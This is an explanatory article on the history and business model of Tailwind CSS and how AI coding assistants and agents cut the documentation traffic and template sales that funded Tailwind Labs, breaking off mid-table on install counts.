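# How AI coding assistants cut off Tailwind Labs' sales from its documentation

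## 2017 to 2019: what Tailwind CSS is and why its users kept the documentation open

Tailwind CSS is a free tool for styling web pages, and Tailwind Labs is the small company that maintains it. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Adam Wathan, wrote that traffic to the tool's documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though Tailwind CSS was bigger than ever. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the comment on his blog. Tailwind Labs relied on sales of a library of ready-made designs, which it advertised to people reading the documentation. Users consulted the documentation often because of the way the tool works.

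### What the framework does

A browser needs two kinds of code to draw a page. HTML holds the content and marks each piece as a heading, a paragraph, a picture and so on. CSS, short for Cascading Style Sheets, sets how each piece looks, from its colour to the space around it. Many developers dislike writing CSS. Twilio's tutorial *Style your Website with Tailwind CSS* (2021) opens with the complaint that the language is long, confusing and inconsistent, and that browsers do not always interpret it the same way.

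A CSS framework is a set of styles that someone else has already written and tested. Bootstrap, the framework Wathan used for years, supplies finished parts, so a developer who gives a button the class `btn` gets Bootstrap's button. This is quick, but the sites look alike. In *Tailwind*, Julia Evans (2018) gave this similarity as her reason for dropping Bootstrap. Evans is a programmer who builds a small website every few months and describes her CSS as mediocre, so she is close to the typical user a framework is meant for.

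Tailwind CSS supplies utility classes, short names that each apply one small piece of styling. Developers combine these classes to build components such as buttons and cards, which Tailwind does not include ready-made. The home page for version 1 said that most frameworks "do too much".

The framework is open source under the MIT licence. Anyone may use the code, change it or build a commercial product on it without paying, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Developers install it with one command from npm, a public package registry. They don't have to register, so the people who wrote the framework never learn who installed it.

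### One card, styled twice

Suppose an online shop wants a small white card telling a customer that an order is on its way. (The documentation page Tailwind CSS's *Utility-First* works through a slightly larger card of the same kind.) In ordinary CSS the developer first writes the HTML and makes up a class name for each part, to serve as a hook:

```html
<div class="order-notice">
  <h4 class="order-notice-title">Order shipped</h4>
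  <p class="order-notice-text">Expect it on Friday.</p>
</div>
```

Then, usually in a separate file, the developer describes what each of those names should look like:

```css
.order-notice {
  background-color: white;
  padding: 1.5rem;
  border-radius: 0.5rem;
  max-width: 24rem;
  margin-left: auto;
  margin-right: auto;
}
.order-notice-title {
  font-weight: 700;
  font-size: 1.25rem;
}
.order-notice-text {
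  color: #718096;
}
```

With Tailwind CSS the second file disappears. The styling moves into the HTML, as a string of names that the framework has already defined:

```html
<div class="bg-white p-6 rounded-lg max-w-sm mx-auto">
  <h4 class="font-bold text-xl">Order shipped</h4>
  <p class="text-gray-600">Expect it on Friday.</p>
</div>
```

The two cards look the same. The table shows what each class means in version 1 of the framework. A rem is a unit of length equal to the page's base text size, normally 16 pixels.

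| Class | What it sets | Effect on the card |
|---|---|---|
| `bg-white` | background colour | white background |
| `p-6` | padding, 1.5rem | 24 pixels of space inside every edge |
| `rounded-lg` | border radius, 0.5rem | corners with an 8-pixel curve |
| `max-w-sm` | maximum width, 24rem | never wider than 384 pixels |
| `mx-auto` | left and right margins, automatic | centred in the space available |
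| `font-bold` | font weight, 700 | bold title |
| `text-xl` | font size, 1.25rem | 20-pixel title |
| `text-gray-600` | text colour, #718096 | mid-grey message |

Many developers dislike this at first sight, and even the documentation describes it as "kind of ugly". Evans's "Buy" button had eleven classes. In exchange, users avoid having to invent names like `order-notice-title` and get more consistent styles. In his 2017 essay *CSS Utility Classes and "Separation of Concerns"*, Wathan counted the text colours in the stylesheets of well-known companies and found 402 at GitLab, 189 at Stripe and 163 at GitHub. Each developer who wanted slightly darker text had written a new value. He argued that a site ends up with only ten or twelve colours if everyone must pick from a fixed list. Evans, who had no confidence in her eye for design, liked having only about thirty widths to choose from.

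A fixed list is something a developer has to know, though, or look up.

### Thousands of names

People who write ordinary CSS also look things up. Evans admitted to searching for how to centre an element "for the 500th time". Many sites explain standard CSS properties such as `padding` and `border-radius`, but class names such as `p-6` and `rounded-lg` are specific to Tailwind CSS, and their official definitions are on Tailwind's own site.

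The list is also very long. Tailwind CSS has thousands of classes, and a given user will never touch most of them, according to *Controlling File Size*, a page of its version 1 documentation. There are so many because the options multiply. The Valley of Code's *Tailwind cheat sheet* lists seven ways to choose the sides of a box (all four, left and right together, top alone and so on) and sixteen sizes, which makes 112 classes for margins, not counting negative margins. Each of these classes also has a version for each range of screen widths, just as `md:p-6` adds padding only on medium screens and larger. In the current documentation, the table on Tailwind CSS's *border-radius* page has 180 rows, all for rounding corners.

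The version 1 stylesheet contained every possible class and came to 2.4 megabytes, far too large to send to someone's phone. A separate tool, PurgeCSS, solved this by deleting the classes a site did not use. The number of classes therefore barely affected visitors to a finished website, but developers had a lot of class names to remember.

Some of that vocabulary follows rules. Padding classes combine `p`, a letter for the side and a number, with each step worth a quarter of a rem. A developer who knows this can guess that `pt-6` puts 1.5rem at the top and `pl-2` puts 0.5rem on the left. Other names are harder to guess. The suffix `lg` means 0.5rem in `rounded-lg`, 1.125rem in `text-lg` and 32rem in `max-w-lg`, and as a prefix, in `lg:p-6`, it refers to the width of the screen. Tailwind calls line height "leading", a typographer's term. Evans probably made an easy mistake when she gave the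 value of `leading-loose` as 1.5 in her class-by-class explanation of her button. The Valley of Code's list gives it as 2 and lists 1.5 for `leading-normal`.

Wathan came to agree with part of the criticism. Answering other founders' questions in *I'm Adam Wathan, I created Tailwind CSS and built a multi-million dollar business*, Wathan (2022) called it a "pointless abstraction" that `mt-4` stands for 16 pixels of margin, and said he would make it 4 pixels if he could start again. He would probably have renamed the `leading` classes too. By then, too many sites depended on the old names to justify changing them for a small gain. Names did occasionally change between versions, so even experienced users had reason to check the documentation. For example, `flex-shrink-0` in the documentation's original card is `shrink-0` in the *Utility-First* page for version 3.

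Users described having to look up class names while they learned Tailwind. In 2018, Redmond wrote in *Learn How to Use Tailwind with an Interactive Cheat Sheet*, on the site Laravel News, that memorising the utilities was "a decent-sized learning curve". He recommended a searchable list by the developer Jay Elaraj, whose entries linked to the official documentation. The Valley of Code's cheat sheet exists because its writer was "constantly referencing the Tailwind docs" and had no muscle memory for the classes yet. In Codeminer42's *How AI Wiped Out 80% of Tailwind’s Revenue*, a developer remembers starting out by repeatedly searching Google for "flex tailwind" and "grid tailwind" to find the right class. The developer found most names intuitive but came across many odd ones, such as `not-italic` for what CSS calls a normal font style.

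*Why I don't recommend Tailwind CSS*, by Fenollosa, gives the fullest description of how users relied on the documentation. He expects newcomers to keep it open in a browser tab and search it constantly. He adds that people also need to look things up when reading someone else's Tailwind code, because a class name like `bg-indigo-500` does not specify the exact shade. He finds the documentation easy to understand and its search "flawless".

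A handful of blog posts can't show how often the average user looked something up, and several of these people were writing years after 2019. Still, admirers and a detractor describe the same habit, and the framework's design gives a good reason for it. Most of them also associate the habit with their early days using the framework. Evans, who used Tailwind CSS for eight years, fondly remembered being able to think "big text", write `text-lg` and move on (*Moving away from Tailwind, and learning to structure my CSS*, Evans, 2026). If practice removes most of the need to look things up, then traffic to the documentation depended heavily on a steady supply of beginners and less on the total number of users.

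In those years, a developer with a question about a class generally had to leave the code editor and go to a web page, such as Tailwind's documentation or a forum like Stack Overflow. That changed with AI coding assistants, language-model tools that answer programming questions or write code on request. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning* gives "Which utility class do I need?" as a typical question that these tools now answer inside the editor.

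### A by-product of abandoned projects

The framework grew, unplanned, out of another project. In 2015 Wathan, a Canadian programmer, told his friend Steve Schoger, a designer, about an idea for a site called Digest, where companies could share the articles their teams were reading. Wathan later said he took a week off work to build a prototype and spent most of it on the styling. He would normally have used Bootstrap, but its new version had switched from Less, an extended form of CSS that he loved, to a rival called Sass that he hated. So he wrote his own styles in Less, mostly Bootstrap-like components with a few small utilities for padding and margins.

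Digest didn't succeed, but Wathan kept copying its stylesheets into new projects, at least four or five of them. He noticed that each time he ended up with more utility classes and fewer components, because a class that added padding was useful on any site, while a button designed for one site was wrong for the next.

One of the later projects was KiteTail, a checkout service for developers that Wathan and Schoger imagined as their future company. Wathan built it live on YouTube and Twitch in front of about a hundred viewers. He thought they were there for the programming, but he recalled in an interview with OfferZen that they kept asking which CSS framework he was using. In the summer of 2017 he decided to release the framework. Another friend, Jonathan Reinink, was about to redesign his own software product and wanted to try the approach. The two sites looked quite different, so the pair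 had to remove whatever was specific to either one. The name Tailwind was meant to go with KiteTail, which never launched. Version 0.1.0 of Tailwind came out on Halloween night, while the team was still finishing the documentation.

A little over a year later, Wathan reported in *Going full time on Tailwind CSS* that the framework had almost 700,000 installs through npm. That figure counts downloads rather than users, since one developer can download a package dozens of times and a company's servers may download it again each time they rebuild a site. Even after a generous allowance for repeat downloads, it is far larger than the audience Wathan could reach directly, about 10,000 Twitter followers and 1,100 members of a chat group. For most other users, the documentation was probably the only regular contact with the people behind the framework.

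### Living on a book and some courses

Wathan began working on Tailwind CSS full-time in January 2019. The framework brought in no money, but he could afford to work on it because he had spent three years selling educational material to programmers. He started with about 3,500 Twitter followers and 1,500 email subscribers. His first book, published in 2016, brought in $61,392 in its first week, and he left his job. A course on testing software written with Laravel, a toolkit for the programming language PHP, earned over $1 million, and another on Vue, a JavaScript framework, made about $300,000. In December 2018, he and Schoger published *Refactoring UI*, a book that teaches interface design to programmers. Its early sales allowed him to work on Tailwind full-time, and it had brought in more than $2.5 million by September 2022.

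Wathan and Schoger sold their book, as they did their later products, to an audience they had attracted with free work. For two years before the book, they gave away design tips on Twitter, some of which took two weeks of nearly full-time work each. Such a business depends on the size of its audience and on its conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy. A free framework could attract a far larger audience than tips could. Wathan said in 2022 that the arrangement works as long as "some percentage" of users see value in paying for something, and he counted the documentation among his most important marketing.

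In the announcement at the end of 2018 he was much less definite. He listed three possible ways to support the work: more books and courses, corporate sponsorship, and premium products such as themes. He could see a market for premium products because Tailwind CSS suited people who were good at design and knew CSS well, and many others wanted a more finished starting point. He made firmer promises only about free material, saying he would complete the many documentation pages still marked "Work in Progress!", add tutorials and component examples, and record a video course.

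The year went more slowly than Wathan had planned. Version 1.0, due in February, came out on 13 May after months of agonising over details such as the format of the configuration file. He wrote a lot of new documentation for it. He also published 22 of roughly forty planned video lessons, which he thought had done a lot to bring in users. Tailwind CSS had the highest satisfaction rating of any framework in the State of CSS survey. In *2019 Year in Review*, Wathan (2019) was still disappointed, mainly because version 1.0 was the only meaningful project he had finished, but also because he had launched nothing new to sell. *Refactoring UI*, the older courses and sponsorship of his podcast nevertheless made it his business's best year financially.

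## 2020 to early 2023: how readers of the documentation became buyers

In March 2019, Wathan showed a prototype on Twitter, a gallery of "hundreds and hundreds" of components whose HTML a developer could copy and adjust. In his history of the project, he wrote that he and Schoger spent the rest of that year building and throwing away business ideas before they settled on this one. They released it as a paid product, Tailwind UI, on 26 February 2020, after working 36 hours straight to meet their own deadline.

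### What Tailwind Labs sold

Tailwind UI was a library of ready-made components, such as menus, forms and price lists, that the framework leaves out. Each component was built from utility classes. A buyer copied its code into a project, then changed the text and any classes that didn't suit.

At launch, half of the library cost $149 and all of it cost $249, according to *Adam Wathan just made $500k in 3 days from his new product* (2020), a thread on Indie Hackers, a forum for people who run small internet businesses. Commenters disagreed about whether the library was worth the price. One valued an experienced developer's time at $100 an hour, so the library would pay for itself if it saved three hours. Another objected that buyers would still have to program the forms and page numbers themselves, and that their sites would look like other people's unless they customised them. Evans had also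 complained that Bootstrap sites looked alike.

In June 2022 the company added templates, which are complete websites for purposes such as a podcast or a conference. The first five cost $99 each. Wathan (2022) explained in *Tailwind UI*, the announcement of the templates, that the idea came from Upcase, a subscription learning site run by the software company thoughtbot. He had been most excited that Upcase subscribers could read the site's own source code and see how people he trusted put a real application together. He wanted his customers to study the templates in the same way.

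He didn't want them to have to choose which ones to learn from, so he introduced an "all-access" licence on the same day. A single payment of $299 bought every component and template in the library and all future additions. This also let the team make odd or specialised templates that might not have sold enough copies on their own.

The next big addition was Catalyst, a kit for React, which is a popular tool for building interfaces out of reusable parts. All-access customers could download a preview in December 2023. Wathan explained in *Introducing Catalyst* that the kit's components build on one another as they would in a real application, whereas most of the library consists of separate examples to copy. In 2025 the company renamed the whole library Tailwind Plus. Wathan assured customers in *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus* that the contents and price had stayed the same.

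The Tailwind CSS website listed these prices in 2026, all of them one-time purchases:

| Purchase | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | one complete website design | $99 |
| Component package | the Marketing, Application UI or Ecommerce components | $149 |
| Tailwind Plus, personal | more than 500 components, every template, Catalyst and all future additions | $299 |
| Tailwind Plus, team | the same, for up to 25 people | $979 |

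Two component packages cost $298, and the whole library cost only a dollar more. A team licence was cheaper than separate personal licences for teams of four or more, and a full team of 25 paid about $39 per person. The library's price had risen by only $50 since 2020, although it now included a third component package, a dozen templates and Catalyst.

An extra customer cost the company very little. Tailwind CSS offers help with accounts and licences but no technical support, and expects buyers to know the framework already. Most of the expense came from designing the library.

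### From a lookup to a purchase

A freelance developer building a client's online shop in the autumn of 2022 might want rounded corners on a product photo but not remember the class. The developer searches the documentation and finds `rounded-lg` in a few seconds. The site also advertises Tailwind UI, and the developer clicks through because there is still a shopping cart to design that afternoon.

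Some of the examples are free; Wathan advertised free previews on launch day. The developer copies one into the project, where it works immediately because the project already uses Tailwind CSS. It is also easy to change because it consists of classes that the developer knows or can look up. For instance, the developer can make a box narrower by changing `max-w-lg` to `max-w-sm`.

The developer then pays $299 for all-access. The licence covers client work and any number of websites. Its main restriction is that buyers can't repackage the designs for resale. Wathan thought not charging per project had helped persuade people to buy.

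The developer gets new templates, and Catalyst a year later, at no charge. They still open the documentation several times a week and see the same advertisement, but have nothing left to buy.

Tailwind Labs spent almost nothing to find customers through its documentation, because it had to write the documentation anyway and serving a page to one more reader costs next to nothing. Facebook advertisers, by contrast, pay to reach each new group of people. Wathan said in 2022 that he expected a much higher return from working on the documentation than from advertising Tailwind UI on Facebook. He had stopped holding Black Friday sales because he preferred marketing with long-term returns.

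The documentation can't have been the company's only sales channel at the start. The first buyers included many people who already followed Wathan and Schoger, and one commenter on the launch thread had bought the library the minute the news reached his inbox. By 2026, Wathan was calling the documentation "the only way people find out about our commercial products" in the comment that Willison reproduced, and he repeated the point in an interview for Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*.

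The other marketing channels weakened as the company grew. In an interview recorded in February 2022 for the podcast Open Threads (2022), Wathan said that running a team had left him and Schoger no time to spend a week on a design tip for Twitter. That September he said he was tweeting less, making no videos and sending newsletters irregularly. This worried him, although sales were still growing.

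### Why customers paid only once

Many software companies charge a monthly or yearly fee. On the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us in 2026, Wathan explained why he hadn't. An online service stops working for customers who stop paying, but HTML that someone has copied into a website keeps working. A subscriber could have downloaded the entire library, cancelled, and come back for one month half a year later to collect whatever was new.

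He also believed that the conversion rate was much higher without a subscription to put people off. He did not expect Tailwind CSS to stay popular, because developers' tools go in and out of fashion, so he wanted to earn as much as possible while it lasted. He told Tighten that he saved his money on the assumption that he might get only five good years.

These explanations date from after sales fell, so hindsight may have influenced them. But Wathan had made a similar case in 2023 on Hackers Incorporated, a podcast he hosted with the software founder Ben Orenstein. The show notes for an episode on lifetime pricing mention the friction of subscriptions, the loss of impulse purchases and the "brutality" of cancellations in businesses that sell content. Orenstein knew the problem from running Upcase, the site that inspired the templates, where subscriptions had plateaued.

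The episode also covered how a lifetime price can bring in more per customer than a subscription. A hypothetical customer who subscribes at $25 a month and cancels after four months would pay $100, about a third of what an all-access customer pays upfront.

*Monetizing open source*, an article posted on Indie Hackers in January 2021, called the one-time price of about $250 a great starting point but predicted that it would make less sense after a couple more years of development. It suggested letting customers permanently keep what they had bought and charging a yearly fee for updates. One reader commented that he would gladly have paid.

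Until 2022, Tailwind Labs sold its content in packages, so it could charge existing customers again when it released a new package. It then switched to an all-access licence, giving up that repeat income in return for a larger first payment. After that, new designs earned money only if they attracted people who hadn't already bought everything.

### Where the revenue came from

A simple formula describes the documentation-to-sales funnel:

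revenue = visits × conversion rate × average price

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documentation gets 500,000 visits a month, one visit in a thousand leads to a purchase, and the average buyer pays $300. That makes 500 sales and $150,000 in revenue a month. If visits rise by 10% and nothing else changes, revenue also rises by 10%, to $165,000.

The trouble is that visits are not all alike. A developer who looks up classes every day makes hundreds of visits a year but can buy the full library only once. With one-time pricing, it makes more sense to count people:

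revenue = new users × share who ever buy × price

The next table follows an imaginary framework for five years, and all its numbers are invented. Two percent of new users buy a $300 library in the year they arrive, nobody buys later, and nobody stops using the framework.

| Year | New users | Total users | Buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 4,000 | $1,200,000 |
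| 3 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 6,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 900,000 | 6,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 | 4,000 | $1,200,000 |

In the fifth year, the framework has more users than ever, but revenue has fallen by a third only because fewer new users arrived than the year before. No users have left, and no competitor has appeared.

For the first three years, the founders of this imaginary company would have had no reason to worry, because users and revenue rose together. They would not have seen trouble in the install count later either, since existing users keep downloading the package for new projects. Yearly renewals would have tied some of the income to the total number of users, but fewer people might have bought in the first place.

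The table simplifies how customers behave. Someone who had used Tailwind CSS for years without buying a component might still pay for a template, so each new product gave the company another chance to sell to its existing users. Beginners probably also mattered even more than the table indicates, since they used the documentation most.

### Three good years

The arrangement worked very well while Tailwind CSS was attracting more new users every year. Tailwind UI brought in $500,000 in its first three days and nearly $2 million in about five months. Excluding those first three days, that is roughly $300,000 a month. By then, Tailwind Labs as a whole had earned over $4 million in under two years. Wathan and Schoger had started the company to publish *Refactoring UI*, so the book probably accounts for most of the rest.

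Wathan thought new releases of the free framework did more for the business than anything else, because they made the tool more exciting and popular, "and that's our funnel for everything". He told Open Threads that one major release had permanently raised baseline monthly sales of the paid library by about 30 or 40%, and that version 3 had raised the baseline again.

The founders began hiring soon after the launch because they couldn't maintain the framework, expand the library and answer customers by themselves. By February 2022 the company had eight people, including Reinink, who had helped create the framework and now ran daily operations. Wathan tried to pay staff more than they would earn elsewhere, and later said nobody had ever needed to ask for a raise. These salaries gave the company large fixed monthly costs, which it paid with income that depended on finding new customers.

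In the same February 2022 interview, Wathan said that the company's biggest job was "warding off the company shrinking", because a product that people buy only once always needs new customers. He wasn't sure how many developers were left who could benefit from Tailwind CSS and hadn't heard of it. But new people were taking up web development every day, and he expected their number to rise each year. "That's what we're betting on," he said. That September he answered dozens of questions on Indie Hackers, but he didn't answer a loyal customer who asked whether there was "truly a never ending number of new developers".

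Wathan also had little interest in other sources of income. People regularly suggested a marketplace or a website builder, and companies proposed partnerships. He turned them all down, even though he thought many of the partnerships would probably have made money. He already had more than he needed and wanted a small company and time to play the guitar.

By September 2022 Tailwind UI was earning seven figures a year and still growing. According to the 2023 show notes of Hackers Incorporated, the business had doubled since it introduced all-access pricing in the summer of 2022. The new pricing may explain much of that growth, but the first templates went on sale the same day and the framework was still gaining users, so nobody can say how much the pricing contributed.

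Revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023. Wathan later said on the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us that developers were still discovering Tailwind CSS then and switching to it from other tools. The paid library also had few competitors, especially free ones. ChatGPT had come out only at the end of November 2022, and most developers had not yet asked an AI system to design a page.

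## 2023 to 2025: how AI assistants replaced both the documentation visit and the paid template

In his interview with Tighten, Wathan said AI had hurt sales in two ways that "kind of stack on top of each other". Developers took their questions about the framework to an assistant, so fewer of them opened the documentation and learned that a paid library existed. They also asked the assistant to produce designs, so fewer of the people who knew about the library needed it.

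The two effects multiply. The company's revenue equals visits × conversion rate × average price, and the first effect lowers visits while the second lowers the conversion rate. If each had fallen by 30%, revenue would have fallen by 51%, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Revenue actually fell about twice as far as documentation traffic, which suggests that both effects contributed.

An AI assistant can replace a developer's visits to the documentation without replacing the paid template, or the reverse. A developer who gets class names from an assistant but wants a professional's design would still buy a template if they had heard of it. Another may read the documentation every day but ignore the advertisement for templates because an assistant can produce a sign-up form in a minute.

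### One pricing page in 2021, 2023 and 2025

Suppose a small company sells booking software to hairdressers and needs a pricing page with three plans. Its developer already uses Tailwind CSS and has never bought anything from Tailwind Labs.

In 2021, a developer building a pricing section starts with an empty page. To place three cards side by side on a wide screen and in a column on a phone, the developer needs a class such as `md:grid-cols-3` and opens the documentation to find it. The developer then looks up classes for the shadow and the size of the price. Tailwind Labs' free editor extension completes class names, but it helps most when the developer already knows roughly what to type. Every visit to the documentation is a chance to notice Tailwind UI and its finished pricing sections. The developer is most likely to buy an hour later, when the cards work but look amateurish.

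In 2023 the developer describes the page to ChatGPT and asks for Tailwind CSS. The answer contains three cards, each along these lines:

```html
<div class="rounded-2xl border border-gray-200 p-8 shadow-sm">
  <h3 class="text-lg font-semibold">Salon</h3>
  <p class="mt-4 text-4xl font-bold">$29 a month</p>
  <ul class="mt-6 space-y-2 text-gray-600">
    <li>Up to five stylists</li>
    <li>Text-message reminders</li>
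  </ul>
  <a href="/signup" class="mt-8 block rounded-lg bg-indigo-500 px-4 py-2 text-center text-white">
    Start free trial
  </a>
</div>
```

This card uses 21 classes, and the developer did not have to look up any of them. The developer might still go to the documentation for an unfamiliar class, but asking ChatGPT is just as easy.

Wathan recalled asking on Twitter around the middle of 2024 for a tool that could take one example of an edit and repeat it across a project. People replied that it would be nice to have. By 2025, coding agents did this routinely.

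The developer now types a one-line request into a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent reads the site's existing pages, writes the new one in the same style and runs the site to check it. The developer gets involved again only when the page is finished. For buttons and cards, the agent may add shadcn/ui, a free collection of components built with Tailwind CSS. In an example from Amplifying's *shadcn/ui*, part of the research group's tests of coding agents, the agent installs six components, including a button, a card, a table and a form, with a single command, then matches their colours to the project's Tailwind setup.

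The table marks where a visit to the documentation or a purchase could still happen.

| Step | 2021, by hand | 2023, chat assistant | 2025, coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying out the cards | visit likely, purchase possible | neither | neither |
| Finding class names | several visits | visit only to check an answer | agent may fetch a page, but no person visits |
| Improving the look | purchase most likely | purchase possible if the developer already knows the library | same as 2023, but free components are one command away |
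| Fixing a mistake | visit likely | visit possible | agent usually tries first |

The generated page doesn't have to be as good as a professional's. Wathan thinks a design from a single prompt is often not fit to release. OpenAI concedes in its advice for designers that GPT-5.4 tends towards generic designs without clear instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results*. But a company that sells booking software may be content with a generic price card.

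Some companies evidently accept the generic Tailwind designs that AI assistants produce. In *Tailwind and slop apps*, Douglas (2026) looked at products announced on the forum Hacker News that appeared to be AI-built. The first four he opened all had variants of the same Tailwind front page, and he reproduced very similar price cards from three of them. Four sites chosen by an irritated programmer are weak evidence of how common this is. Douglas takes the look as a sign of a rushed product, so a distinctive design may still be worth paying for, but Tailwind UI was never the obvious place to get one because it sold the same components to everybody.

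People can also generate interfaces for jobs that nobody would have paid for. Wathan needed an illustration of a rising chart for a template, but the file from the team's design program scaled badly. He pasted a screenshot into v0, a service that builds interfaces on request, and asked for a small tool with sliders for adjusting the chart. He made a clean version with it and didn't expect to use the tool again.

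### How a model can write Tailwind CSS without the website

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a large collection of writing, including public code. Tailwind's class names, which people struggle to memorise, suit this method well because they are short and recur in the same combinations. About 1.05 million code repositories depended on the framework in early 2026, according to *tailwindcss*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' directory of open-source packages. The official documentation and many tutorials and cheat sheets are also public, which gives models more to learn from. After training, a model can produce `rounded-lg` without accessing Tailwind's website.

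The models may also have picked up some of the paid product's style. In August 2025 Wathan jokingly apologised on X for having made every button in Tailwind UI `bg-indigo-500` five years earlier, because AI-generated interfaces now had the same colour. The website devtake quotes the post in an article on how to recognise such interfaces. The joke doesn't establish where the models got their indigo, but Tailwind UI is a plausible source, because the company showed some components for free and thousands of customers put others on public websites.

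Tailwind code has another advantage as training material, because its styling is in the markup. A model given only a page's HTML can connect `bg-white` and `rounded-lg` with a card's appearance, but a class name like `order-notice` doesn't indicate how the element looks.

Researchers built WebSight, a collection of 2 million artificial web pages, to train models to turn screenshots into code. They had language models invent site concepts, such as one for a restaurant chain, and then write the pages. *Unlocking the conversion of Web Screenshots into HTML Code with the WebSight Dataset* (2024) explains that they chose Tailwind CSS over traditional CSS partly because its concise code is easier for models to learn from, though they did not test this. Anyone who trains a model on WebSight adds 2 million Tailwind pages to its training data.

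Not everyone agrees that Tailwind suits AI best. Spatie's *From Tailwind to StyleX* (2026) describes how the developer Sébastien Henau moved a side project to StyleX, which makes him write out full CSS property names in a separate block of code. He finds Tailwind faster to write by hand, but a model was doing much of the typing, and he found that it benefited from having one obvious way to do things and named values it could look up in a file. He could also review its changes more easily. Henau grants that a line of Tailwind shows what an element looks like, whereas with StyleX he has to find the definition. This is one person's experience on one project, but it fits the idea that styling in the markup helps most with new pages and less with keeping a large site consistent.

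Tailwind changes after a model is trained, so a model trained before version 4 can't have learned what was new in it. Agents can fill this gap by retrieving the documentation. The agent's software requests a page and adds its text to the model's input, next to the developer's instructions. The model uses details from the text, such as a class name, to write the code. The developer never sees the page or any line about Tailwind Plus on it.

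### Readers who cannot buy

An agent's request may look like a visit in a website's logs, but it does nothing to turn documentation readers into customers. Tailwind Labs hasn't published a breakdown of human and agent traffic to its site, but companies that host documentation for others have, and their figures show how fast the proportions changed.

GitBook found that AI tools accounted for roughly 9% of page views on its customers' sites in January 2025 and 41% in December, and that AI page views had grown about fivefold or a little more. These figures imply that page views by people probably fell during the year, although December is a slow month for work.

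The trend continued on sites hosted by another company, Mintlify. In *The state of agent traffic in documentation (March 2026)*, its co-founder Wang (2026) sorted thirty days of requests by user-agent header, which identifies the program making the request. Coding agents made 45.3% of the requests and ordinary browsers 45.8%. Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made 95% of the agent requests. In July, Mintlify (2026) counted 213 million agent requests and 105 million human visits.

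These dates also help explain the first effect. Tailwind's documentation traffic had been falling since 2023, but at the start of 2025 AI tools still made up less than a tenth of page views on GitBook's sites. So agents reading the documentation for developers probably replaced few of the visits lost in the first two years. Most developers were probably getting answers that the model had learned in training, which produce no page views.

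Wathan didn't say whether his 40% decline includes requests from agents. Many analytics tools count a visit when a script runs in the visitor's browser, and an agent that downloads only the text doesn't run it. If Tailwind's figure includes agents, human traffic fell by more than 40%. Suppose the site had 100 visits in early 2023, all by people, and 60 in January 2026, 20 of them by agents. Visits by people would have fallen by 60%.

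An assistant can still send people to a website when they click a link in its answer. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams that run documentation sites to measure this referral traffic separately. For a company in Tailwind's position, this is the part of AI traffic that could lead to a sale.

### Why models choose Tailwind CSS

Fewer people were reading the documentation, but use of the framework kept growing, partly because language models produced Tailwind code without being asked for it. Wathan told Tighten that all the AI tools "spit out code that uses Tailwind". In *Tailwind není jediná cesta* ("Tailwind is not the only way"), published in the Czech magazine Zdroják, Pavelka (2026) complained that a model will answer with Tailwind even when the question didn't mention it.

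In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) measured which tools the coding agent chooses when a request names none. They set up four small new projects and wrote 100 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication". They ran the requests that suited each project three times with each of three Claude models, undoing all changes between runs, and collected 2,430 responses.

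Ninety of these were about styling, and the researchers could identify a main choice in 76. The agent chose Tailwind CSS in 52 of those 76 cases (68%), wrote its own CSS in 13, and chose CSS Modules, which keeps each component's ordinary CSS separate, in 10. For ready-made components, it picked shadcn/ui in 64 of 71 cases. Its usual alternatives, such as Radix UI and Chakra UI, were also free.

The total overstates how often the models chose Tailwind unprompted by the existing code. Amplifying's *Tailwind CSS* splits the same results by project. In a project using Next.js, a toolkit for building React sites, the setup already included Tailwind. The three models chose it there 87 to 100% of the time, and one began its answer by stating that Tailwind was already installed. In a plainer React project, the rates were 27%, 33% and 67%. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen answers, so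 the differences between models may be chance, but the gap between the projects is much larger. Claude Code mostly kept what was already in the project, where a person or a starter template had chosen Tailwind.

Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether an agent favours a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence about the effect of popularity, though for another programming language, Python. The study gave eight models 525 tasks whose descriptions didn't name a library. The models used NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had passed 100,000 downloads. All of the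 models preferred established libraries to newer ones that were gaining popularity faster.

The study didn't cover web styling, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, but it makes it more plausible that Tailwind's popularity among people led to its popularity among models. Twist and colleagues also found that the tools a model recommends in words poorly predict the ones it uses in code, so asking a chatbot for its favourite CSS framework is a weak test of which one it will use.

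Some AI systems are set up to use Tailwind, so a person who asks for a page gets it without choosing it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggests Tailwind CSS and shadcn/ui for new web apps. *Generative UI* (2026) had models build complete interactive pages and required Tailwind in their standing instructions. *WebGen-R1* (2026), which trained models to produce whole websites, also fixed Tailwind as the styling tool.

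The pattern could reinforce itself. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that future models will learn from today's AI-generated sites, making the web look more uniform. The paper is about design, but the same loop would favour the framework those sites use. Nobody has measured how much this has contributed to Tailwind's growth. It can't explain Tailwind's initial lead, because Tailwind had already overtaken Bootstrap on npm in late 2022, with 4.5 million downloads a week, according to Tailwind Weekly's *Tailwind CSS is now the most popular CSS framework on NPM*.

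### What the install count measures

Wathan's 2024 job advertisement, *We're hiring a Design Engineer + Staff Engineer*, reported over 30 million installs of the framework a month, or about 7 million a week. *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* (Wathan, 2026), published on 9 September 2026, reported over 110 million a week, about sixteen times as many in less than three years.

The package's npm page (*Tailwind CSS*) and the security company Socket's site show weekly download counts for the period in between.

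| Date | Installs per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 4.5 million | Tailwind Weekly |
| 2024 | about 7 million | Wathan |
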